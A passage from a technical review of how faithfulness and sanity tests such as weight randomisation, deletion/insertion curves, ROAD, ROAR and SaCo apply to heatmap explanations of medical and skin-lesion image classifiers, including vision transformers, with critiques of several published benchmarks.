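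The 20% variation between equally accurate models is about as large as the first and biggest fall under randomisation. Either the models rely on different features, or the maps vary for reasons that have little to do with the predictions. Young and colleagues favour the first explanation, citing a model whose map highlighted the dark corners of the picture. However, models with equal AUC can disagree about individual patients. In that example, one model was 99.9% confident of melanoma and the other 99.6% confident of nevus, so it is unsurprising that their maps differed. Differences would be more worrying on images where the models agree.

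Maps that passed the checks could still be uninformative. All 30 models misclassified one nevus as a melanoma, and the Grad-CAM map covered almost the entire lesion, so it did not show which feature led to the error.

### Repeatability on chest X-rays

A later radiology paper includes the reference score missing from the melanoma study. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on CNNs that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (air around the lung). A method passed the randomisation test if its maps from before and after randomisation were less alike than maps of randomly paired images. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, although guided backpropagation had failed in 2018. XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over image regions, failed on both,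 although it located disease best.

Arun and colleagues then trained the same network twice and compared the maps. For pneumothorax, six of the eight methods, including Grad-CAM, had an average SSIM below 0.5. In comparison, the outlines from two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax had an SSIM of 0.976. For pneumonia, Grad-CAM scored above 0.5.

XRAI had the most repeatable maps on both datasets, with scores of 0.643 and 0.836, but this is not clearly a strength because XRAI failed the randomisation test. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because it ignores the model, so agreement between models is a strength only if the map also passes that test.

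The team also measured how well the maps located disease. For pneumonia, they averaged all the boxes that experts had drawn and used that same average for every patient. It located the disease better than every method except XRAI.

### Objections to the randomisation test

A map can stay similar after the model's weights are randomised even though the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an untrained network may respond to the only object in a picture, and a trained network should respond to it too, so similar maps would be correct for both.

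To avoid this, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of the two determine the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the check. HAM10000 has the original problem because its images show single, mostly central lesions. If a Grad-CAM map stays on the mole after randomisation, that doesn't prove Grad-CAM is independent of the model. Pictures that combine two lesions, only one of which determines the label, would make a fairer test.

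Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also object to the scoring. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance in the SSIM formula between its maps from before and after randomisation is close to zero, and the method gets an excellent score. This favours noisy gradient maps over smooth ones.

They also show that randomising from the top down leaves much of the model intact. If the trained lower layers barely respond to plain skin, it will stay unimportant whatever happens above them, and a faithful map should show this. Connections that carry a layer's input past the layer preserve even more. In a CNN with such connections, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. Vision transformers have these connections around every attention step and feed-forward layer, so they probably have the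 same problem.

Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. This is a strong argument against using the randomisation test to rank methods. The test is still useful for rejecting a map that stays the same after the output has changed, so developers should report the changes in the map and the output together. They can also start randomising from the bottom layer, which destroys the trained early features first. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this variant.

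### Randomisation tests on vision transformers

No randomisation test of ViT heatmaps on skin images alone appears to have been published since the start of 2025. The closest is in *qZACH-ViT*, where Angelakis (2026) randomised small ViTs trained on seven medical datasets, including DermaMNIST, which derives from HAM10000. The test used only four images per dataset, 28 in total, and pooled the results.

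| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Gradient attention rollout passes by rank correlation, and the overlap of its most important patches is close to the 0.10 expected by chance. It fails completely by cosine similarity, because its maps seem unchanged, but cosine similarity is misleading for maps that are positive and nearly flat. Two unrelated maps that each vary by only 5% around the same average still have a cosine similarity of about 0.998. The score of 1.000 for gradient attention rollout suggests that its maps were nearly flat even before randomisation.

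Rank measures are the better guide here, and by these measures all four methods depend on the model's weights. Attention rollout kept more of its original pattern than the other methods did. However, the models classified skin conditions poorly, with an F1 score of about 0.35 averaged over the diagnoses, so the result may not hold for an accurate classifier.

Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, give clearer evidence, though from photographs of cattle. They kept three ViT-Base models and three CNNs fixed and trained only linear classifiers on top. For the ViTs, they made their main map by multiplying activations by gradients at the input of the last layer, much as HiResCAM does. Maps from one half of the trained classifiers had a correlation of at least 0.95 with maps from the other half. Randomising the classifier lowered the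 correlation with the original map to between 0.025 and 0.191 across the six models, and randomising only the network's last block lowered it to about zero.

They also tested LeGrad, which builds its map from the gradients of attention weights in many layers. After they randomised the last layer, its maps still had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.96 with the originals, although the predicted class changed in 4 to 8 of the 12 images, depending on the model. Binder and colleagues' defence of unchanged maps does not apply to those images, because the output changed. LeGrad's maps stopped resembling the originals only as more layers were randomised, so a test that randomises every layer at once would have missed the problem.

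### Tiny changes to the image

A map can depend on the weights and still be too unstable to use. Adebayo and colleagues cite an attack by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who altered photographs in ways people could not see. The predicted label stayed the same, but the heatmaps changed substantially.

A gradient map can change completely between two images that look the same and get almost the same score. Suppose a pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and the melanoma score contains the term 0.001 × sin(1000x). The gradient of this term is cos(1000x), which is +1 at x = 0 and about −1 at x = 0.0031. The score is almost the same at both points, and the change in brightness is smaller than one step in an ordinary digital image. The map is correct in both cases because the gradient did change, but a clinician who wants to know why the model suspects melanoma would get two different answers for what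 looks like the same picture.

Deliberate attacks are unlikely in a clinic, but a second photograph, a new crop or stronger file compression also changes the pixels. Angelakis added slight random noise to the images and found that the maps before and after had cosine similarities of 0.989 for Grad-CAM and 0.994 for attention rollout. These figures are not very reassuring, because cosine similarity also fell little when all the weights were random. A purely random map scored 1.000 because it did not depend on the image. A better check for dermatology would be to photograph the same mole twice, confirm that the probabilities agree, and compare how the two maps rank the patches.

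### What a pass shows

Passing this test shows that the map depends on the trained weights. A faithful map must do so, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass and still be uninformative. For example, a program could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the patches with the results. Its map would be identical on every run and would change completely after the weights were randomised, but it would contain no information about the lesion.

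These checks would also fail to detect Grad-CAM's flaw in the lesion and ruler example. That map depends on the weights, yet it peaks on a ruler that lowers the melanoma score. To find out whether the highlighted patches influence the score, a developer has to remove them and run the model again.

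## Testing faithfulness by removing image patches

If a heatmap is faithful, removing the patches it ranks highest should change the model's output more than removing patches at random. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) based the deletion and insertion tests on this idea, and these are now the most common tests of faithfulness. Neither test needs a lesion outline. Scoring against an outline would penalize a map for highlighting ink beside a mole, even if the model relied on that ink.

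### The two tests step by step

The deletion test takes one image and one diagnosis:

1. Make the heatmap and rank the patches from most to least important.
2. Record the model's probability for the diagnosis on the complete image.
3. Remove the highest-ranked patches, for example the top 5%, and record the probability again.
4. Continue until no patches are left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of patches removed and compute the area under the curve.

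A steep fall gives a small area, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a developer measures the melanoma probability at five points, once in the map's order and once in a random order.

| Patches removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
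| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

With straight lines between the points, the area for the map's order is:

0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.30

The map beats the random order by 0.25. The 0.30 means little by itself, because some models lose confidence quickly whichever patches are removed. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs, and a CNN's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. With that many pixels replaced, almost any map would have looked excellent without a random order for comparison.

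Hooker and colleagues also used an edge detector as a control. Tests on skin images need another control, a map that is brightest at the centre of every picture, where most lesions are. If Grad-CAM does no better than this map, it provides no information beyond where lesions usually are.

Some papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area. If both tests fill removed patches in the same way, this difference averages zero for random orders, because both tests then give the model pictures with a random selection of patches. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) tests a model that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. It reports −0.069 for attention rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM, and concludes that rollout is significantly more faithful. But both scores are negative, so if the paper filled patches in the same way in both tests, both maps did worse than the average random order.

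### Why painting over a patch does not remove it

Most software "removes" a patch by painting over it. As with SHAP, the model has never seen such pictures, so a drop in the melanoma probability may come from the painted squares rather than the loss of the mole.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that blacking out patches of everyday photographs shifted a CNN's predictions towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photographs showed. They then removed the regions ranked highest by each of four LIME explanations, one of which was a random explanation. All four removals changed the CNN's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the real explanations from the random one. A skin classifier can only output diagnoses, so it has to assign the blacked-out squares to one of them.

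The colour used to fill a removed patch can even reverse which patch looks important. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a melanoma score equals the brightness of a skin patch minus twice the brightness of a mole patch. The skin patch has a brightness of 0.9 and the mole patch 0.2.

| Filling | Fall in score when it replaces the skin | Fall in score when it replaces the mole |
|---|---|---|
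| Black (0) | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Average brightness (0.7) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Both rows use the same model and picture. With black filling, the deletion test favours a map that ranks the skin first, because blackening the mole raises the melanoma score. With average filling, it favours a map that ranks the mole first.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result for linear models. Filling with zeros makes Integrated Gradients one of the best possible methods on the deletion test, whereas adding uniform noise makes plain gradients the best. They also compared more than 15 methods on real networks, including a ViT, and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed with the filling.

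Insertion rankings were steadier in their experiments, but about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data. A high score may therefore mostly reflect how quickly a map restores something recognisable. For most fillings, the model also predicted a class confidently when the filling covered the entire picture, so developers should record the probability at 100% removal, as they should for SHAP.

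### Better ways to remove a patch

None of the fillings Picard and colleagues tested as replacements for image patches both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. Each available remedy involves a trade-off.

Blurring takes the least effort. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred picture because sharp edges can create false evidence. For example, an oval region restored to a plain canvas may look like a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from what remains. Jain and colleagues found that blurring reduced the bias without removing it, and that they could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over. Blurring a mole would hide its fine structure but leave its colour and approximate size, so the test could fail to detect that a model relies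 on those.

A filling that blends in with its surroundings is harder for the model to detect. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, compute each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, then add a little noise:

x = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves all the equations together. The team calls the test ROAD, for "remove and debias". They ranked eight heatmap methods on small photographs twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, and rose to 0.58 with the new filling.

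ROAD fills removed patches from the neighbouring pixels, so it should work well for removing a ruler on plain skin. Inside a mole, the neighbouring pixels are also mole, so the fill puts back much of the colour that the test is meant to remove.

Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. With a random 90% of pixels replaced, the retrained model still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for the original model. This suggests that most of the original model's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the altered images rather than from lost information.

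Retraining takes considerable computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five models on each. On the small photographs that Rong and colleagues used, ROAR took 3,903 seconds per heatmap method and ROAD took 33. Retraining changed the ranking of methods much less when the filling blended in with the surrounding image, so Rong and colleagues consider it unnecessary.

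A more basic problem is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a new model, not the one that the heatmap explains. If the original classifier relied on purple ink, a new one trained without the ink could learn to use the mole instead. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and a map that correctly marked the ink would fail the test.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the positions of the removed pixels, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. A mole-shaped hole in a dermoscopic image would still show the lesion's size and outline.

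Vision transformers offer a fourth option, attention masking, which stops the other tokens from using the removed patch. The mask has to apply from the first layer, because by later layers the patch's information has spread to other tokens. Dropping the patch token before the first layer has the same effect. Jain and colleagues found that a ViT with dropped tokens usually kept its prediction even when large parts of the photograph were missing. The deletion test also worked again, because removing the regions highlighted by the model's explanation changed more predictions than removing random ones.

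Jain and colleagues conclude that a ViT needs no retraining for such tests, although Covert and colleagues saw predictions drift when many patches were missing. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues checked whether the predicted class changed, while Covert and colleagues used a stricter check, comparing the probabilities of all classes. The stricter check is more relevant to deletion curves because they plot probabilities. The later part of a curve, where many patches are missing, is therefore less reliable than the beginning.

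Attention masking also requires access to the model's internals, and it can only remove whole patches. Masking a hair that crosses ten patches would also remove the skin in those patches. In a system that combines a ViT with a CNN, the CNN would still receive the full image.

Recent papers on heatmaps test faithfulness in different ways. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches of a ViT to zero one by one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) fills the removed areas with black, mean or blurred pixels and averages the scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two fillings and also measures how little of the image must be removed to change the predicted class. Separate results for each filling are more useful than an average, which can hide that the ranking of two methods depends on the filling.

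### Seven methods on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Medicine MEVIS in Bremen, compares removal methods in detail, but on breast MRI rather than skin images. It tests heatmaps for a classifier that labels each breast separately as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A DINOv3 vision transformer processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. The team held out 116 of its 1,022 samples for testing, and no patient appeared in more than one data split.

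The study compared seven methods. Earlier sections covered five of them: last-layer attention, attention rollout, gradient attention rollout, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The other two are Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by their class gradients, and GMAR, which uses gradients to weight the heads in a rollout. The study extends *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, which tested only Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, on 2D images.

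The team removed patches in four ways and recorded the model's confidence in steps of 5%. "Black" and "white" were values far outside the range of the scans, while "minimum" was the darkest value in each image. The table gives the deletion areas for class-specific maps. A smaller area is better.

| Method | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
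| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scores 0.347 and a random order scores 0.355, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the scores are 0.336 and 0.512, and the intervals are far apart. Grad-CAM's score hardly changes across the four columns. The random order's score changes much more, because black patches ruin the prediction wherever they are. A reader given only Grad-CAM's 0.347 could not tell that the test had failed.

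Poolpol and colleagues write that when removed patches are replaced with a fixed intensity, the methods perform much like a random removal order. Their results support this for black but not for white, where Grad-CAM's interval (0.314 to 0.350) lies below that of the random order (0.383 to 0.435). Filling with the minimum value separates Grad-CAM from the random order almost as well as attention masking does. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the extreme value chosen for black, and a less extreme fill may be adequate for a model that does not allow masking.

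They also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. But Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the top two methods in all four columns. They swap first place, but their intervals overlap in every column, so the swaps could be due to chance.

More surprisingly, Grad-CAM clearly beats HiResCAM under attention masking. HiResCAM had the better theoretical case, even without a proof for models like this one. Gradients at single patches may be noisy, in which case Grad-CAM would benefit from averaging them.

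### Comparing maps with and without a class

Grad-CAM has an advantage over attention maps in these tests because they track the confidence for one class, and only Grad-CAM uses that class. To compare the two kinds of map on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues made class-independent versions of the gradient methods by using the absolute values of the gradients and averaging each method's maps over the three classes. The deletion areas below all come from attention masking.

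| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | not available | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | not available | 0.413 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

When the class information is averaged out, last-layer attention (0.407) beats Grad-CAM (0.475), whose interval now overlaps with that of the random order. Much of Grad-CAM's lead in the first comparison therefore came from its use of the class. Using the class is an advantage when the question is why the model predicted malignant rather than benign, but plain attention did about as well as anything else here at showing which regions influenced the model's output at all.

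The averaged Grad-CAM, however, is an artificial method that nobody would show to a clinician. Taking absolute values turns evidence against a class into evidence for it, which may harm Grad-CAM more than the other methods. Poolpol and colleagues describe the conversion as a simple means of comparison, not necessarily the best one. GMAR's figures also need caution, because the paper gives its class-specific score under attention masking as 0.412 in one place and 0.445 in another.

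The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 57%. It was better at separating malignant cases from the rest, with an AUC of 0.81, but it found only 53% of them. Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task and one architecture, and that the ranking may not carry over to stronger models. They add, correctly, that a map can be faithful to a poor model. But the low accuracy makes it important whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true class, because the two differ for about 50 of the 116 samples. Poolpol and colleagues list this choice among those that affect results but do not state which class they tracked.

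A map's appearance was a poor guide to its deletion score. In a malignant case, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed widely. In a case without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout produced clearly different maps but scored nearly the same.

### Testing groups of pixels separately

Deletion and insertion use only the order in which a map ranks the patches. A map that gives two patches values of 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, although the second implies a much larger difference in influence. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object to this in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They also object to cumulative removal, because the lowest-ranked pixels disappear only after all the others have gone, so the test never measures what they contribute when the rest of the image is intact.

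Their measure, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by importance and divide them into equal groups, usually ten.
2. Add up the heatmap values in each group.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, leaving the rest intact, and record how far the confidence falls.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher heatmap value causes at least as large a fall, add the difference between their heatmap values to the score. Otherwise, subtract it.
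5. Divide the score by the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs.

Suppose three groups of patches have heatmap values of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each one lowers the melanoma probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. Removing the first group lowers the probability more than removing either of the others, as the heatmap predicts, so the differences in heatmap value, 3 and 5, are added. Removing the second lowers it less than removing the third, contrary to the heatmap, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. SaCo is (3 + 5 − 2) / (3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and random maps average 0.

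Wu and colleagues compared SaCo with four existing measures, using ten heatmap methods and three vision transformers on everyday photographs. The existing measures had an average rank correlation of 0.48 with one another, but only 0.18 to 0.22 with SaCo. The four correlate with one another because they all remove pixels cumulatively and ignore the size of the heatmap values. In one photograph, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 for a good map, a poor one and a random one. Removing the remaining pixels lowered it very little further, and all three maps got high scores. SaCo gave the random map a score near zero.

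A low correlation alone would not show that SaCo measures something useful, because pure noise would also correlate poorly with the other measures. The SaCo scores for variants of the attention map are better evidence. Last-layer attention scored 0.18, combining all the layers raised this to 0.25, and adding gradients raised it to 0.46. These increases are expected, because last-layer attention leaves out the earlier layers and the gradients.

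SaCo has weaknesses too. It paints over pixels, although only a tenth of the picture at a time, and it can miss duplicated evidence. If either half of a mole is enough for a melanoma diagnosis, removing one half barely changes the model's output, and a correct map gets a poor score. Cumulative deletion eventually removes both halves, so the two tests complement each other.

The number of groups can also change which method scores higher, so someone who chose it after seeing the results could decide which method came out ahead. With five groups, the 2020 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf scored 0.57 and another method, ATTCAT, scored 0.32. With twenty groups, ATTCAT scored 0.36 and the Chefer method scored 0.29.

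### A protocol to fix in advance

The same freedom exists at every step of these tests, so developers should write down the following choices before they look at any map:

1. **The class.** Track the probability of the diagnosis that the map explains, normally the predicted one, even when the prediction is wrong. Compare class-specific maps with each other, and report attention maps separately.
2. **The removal method.** For a vision transformer, use attention masking from the first layer, and repeat the test with one filling that suits skin. Choose the step size, and the number of groups for SaCo, on separate validation images.
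3. **The controls.** Run perhaps 20 random orders per image and average their areas. Include the map that is always brightest in the centre.
4. **The confidence interval.** For each image, subtract the map's deletion area from the average random area, then compute the interval for the mean difference. Comparing both orders on the same image removes much of the variation between images. If patients contributed several images, resample patients instead of images.

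With 200 images from different patients, a mean difference of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.30 / √200, or about 0.08 to 0.16. This interval excludes zero, so the map would pass. If it included zero, the developer would have no evidence that the map ranks patches better than chance, even if the map covered the lesion well.

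## How the methods compare in medical and skin images

The published comparisons don't provide one fair ranking of heatmap methods for skin classifiers. They use different models, images and measures, and most lack a random removal order as a control. Their disagreements are still useful because many can be traced to how the tests work.

### Eleven methods and one skin dataset

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested 11 heatmap methods on a CNN (ResNet-50), a ViT-Base, and CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions. The test images were everyday photographs and ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, including DermaMNIST, the small version of HAM10000. The methods included Grad-CAM, several kinds of gradient map, and occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the model's confidence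 falls. The study did not test attention maps or SHAP.

The team scored every method on six measures:

- **Insertion and deletion areas**, as in the previous section.
- **PIC**, which starts from a blurred picture, restores regions in the map's order and tracks the model's confidence relative to the original picture.
- **AIC**, which does the same but records whether the predicted class is correct.
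- **Infidelity**, which adds noise to the picture and compares the change in the output with the change that the map predicts.
- **Sensitivity**, the largest change in the map when the picture changes slightly.

The team ranked each method on six measures and averaged the ranks. On the ViT-Base, Grad-CAM came first overall and led on everyday photographs, CT scans, eye images and microscopy. It came fourth on the ResNet-50. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, came first on the ResNet-50 but near the bottom on the ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody should transfer a method from one kind of model to another without checking it.

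Skin images were an exception to Grad-CAM's lead, with guided backpropagation ranking first on the ViT-Base. The paper's selection guide recommends guided backpropagation for dermatology, although it failed the 2018 randomisation test most clearly of the methods. The table shows six of the 11 methods on DermaMNIST, with values from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. The last column is a recalculation that counts PIC and AIC as one measure.

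| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | PIC and AIC (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Average rank | Recalculated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.092 | 0.078 | 0.579 | 0.104 | 0.047 | 4.33 | 4.8 |
| Plain gradient | 0.092 | 0.078 | 0.575 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 4.50 | 4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.194 | 0.188 | 0.594 | 0.096 | 0.980 | 4.50 | 5.2 |
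| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.562 | 0.084 | 0.019 | 4.67 | 4.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.565 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 4.83 | 4.6 |
| Random-direction Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.547 | 0.115 | 0.067 | 7.67 | 7.2 |

The PIC and AIC values are identical to three decimal places throughout the supplement. They should differ, because one measures confidence and the other correctness, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The published ranking therefore counts the same numbers twice. Counting them once moves Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad into first place and drops Grad-CAM from joint second to fifth. The ranking is too unstable to be a good reason to choose guided backpropagation, or any other method, for skin images.

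The paper's summary table gives average ranks of 3.83 for guided backpropagation and 4.33 for Grad-CAM, while the supplement gives 4.33 and 4.50. The two methods are in the same order in both, but the paper doesn't explain why the numbers differ.

### Why insertion and deletion disagree

Grad-CAM came first or second on four of the six measures and last on the other two. It had the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. Kowsar and colleagues found a similar split on everyday photographs and suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps restore the model's confidence quickly but include a lot of irrelevant area.

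The shape of the maps probably matters too. Gradient maps tend to mark scattered pixels. Removing these damages the texture of the whole picture, so the model can lose confidence even if the pixels were unimportant. Restoring them to an empty picture gives the model only specks. Grad-CAM marks a compact area, which can be removed without damaging the rest of the picture and is easier to recognise when restored to an empty one.

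The result for random-direction Integrated Gradients supports this explanation. This method follows randomly chosen paths, and the team included it as a lower bound that any useful method should beat. On DermaMNIST, it had the best deletion area of all 11 methods, by a tiny margin. A fairer test would average every map over the same patches before ranking them, so that all methods remove areas of the same shape.

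The team rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which affects two of the other measures, infidelity and sensitivity. Infidelity uses the map to predict how much the output will change, so it depends on the map's original signs and units. A map that correctly predicts a fall of 0.1 can't do so once rescaling has removed its negative values. Rescaling can also turn a trivial change in a nearly flat map into a large one, which may have contributed to Grad-CAM's very poor sensitivity of 0.980.

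### Which model, and which pictures

The "ViT-Base" in the medical tests may not be a plain vision transformer. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how gradients pass through ReLU units, and a standard ViT has none, so the two methods should give the same map. They had identical insertion and deletion areas on everyday photographs, but their insertion areas on the eye images in RetinaMNIST were 0.069 and 0.201. The supplement lists the medical weights as "MedViT-Base", and MedViT is also a published design that combines convolutions with attention. If the team used that design, Grad-CAM's success on the medical images is weaker evidence that it works on the standard ViTs that many skin papers use.

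On CLIP, occlusion ranked best on the skin images, with an average rank of 2.83 in the summary table and 3.00 in the supplement. Its insertion area (0.479) was larger than its deletion area (0.458), but for the other ten methods, the deletion area was the larger of the two. If both tests filled removed pixels in the same way, those ten methods ordered pixels worse than a random ordering would on average.

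Occlusion's lead also depends on a sensitivity of exactly 0.000, meaning its maps did not change when the team added noise. Kowsar and colleagues attribute a similar zero on the ResNet-50 to the method's deterministic sliding window, but Grad-CAM has no random step either, and its maps changed. A blank map would also score zero, so the occlusion maps need inspection before anyone treats the score as evidence of stability.

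Even a flawless ranking of the methods on DermaMNIST would be hard to apply in a clinic. Standard MedMNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels, and the team enlarged small images to 224 by 224. Each 16-by-16-pixel patch therefore covers only about four original pixels, so hairs, ruler ticks and the fine structure of a mole are mostly lost. The team also scored only correctly classified images, and only for models with an AUC of at least 0.80. They acknowledge that explanations of wrong predictions matter clinically and need separate study.

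### Grad-CAM against rollout

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* is a smaller comparison that does include an attention method. It tests Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout on four transformers: a standard ViT, DeiT (trained with help from a CNN), DINO (first trained without labels) and Swin. The team fine-tuned each model on 17,092 microscope images of blood cells and, separately, on 780 breast ultrasound images. The tests used 520 blood cell images and 117 ultrasound images. Each table entry gives the deletion area, then the insertion area.

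| Images and method | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.52 |
| Blood cells, gradient rollout | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.69 |
| Ultrasound, gradient rollout | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.50 |

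In the paper's table, Grad-CAM scores better than rollout in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five, and the same in one. This contradicts the paper's claim that Grad-CAM "consistently outperforms" rollout across all four models. On blood cells, rollout scores better on both measures for Swin and on deletion for the standard ViT. Some of the differences, such as 0.61 against 0.63 on 117 images, are too small to mean much without confidence intervals.

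Grad-CAM's lead on DINO is much more convincing, because it is large on blood cells, clear on ultrasound, and present in both measures. But this result is specific to DINO with Grad-CAM, so it doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that DINO is generally the easiest model to explain. With gradient rollout, DINO's insertion area on blood cells is no better than DeiT's and lower than Swin's.

Grad-CAM's areas for Swin and the standard ViT are poor enough to suggest a problem with how the team applied the method. The paper says only that the maps came from "a selected transformer layer", and the choice of layer can make a Grad-CAM map useful or blank. The paper also doesn't describe how the team adapted rollout to Swin. The standard rollout formula doesn't apply to Swin, which has no class token and keeps attention within small windows. These undescribed choices may explain part of the disagreement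 with the later breast MRI study, in which the two class-specific methods tied under attention masking.

In an older study, *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) compared attention with other methods on chest X-rays but left out Grad-CAM. They trained a ViT-Base to distinguish COVID-19, other lung infections and healthy lungs, which it did with 95.4% accuracy. On 300 images, they removed sets of pixels and measured the correlation between the map's values for those pixels and the model's output. A perfect map would score 1.

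| Method | Faithfulness correlation (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 ± 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.16 ± 0.18 |

All three scores are low. LIME was at a disadvantage because the team reduced each LIME map to its two most important regions and gave every pixel a value of one or zero. The team also ignored the sign of the correlation for rollout, which gave that method an advantage. Their reason was that rollout isn't tied to a class, so a negative correlation might reflect evidence for another diagnosis, but they acknowledge that this may not be the best solution.

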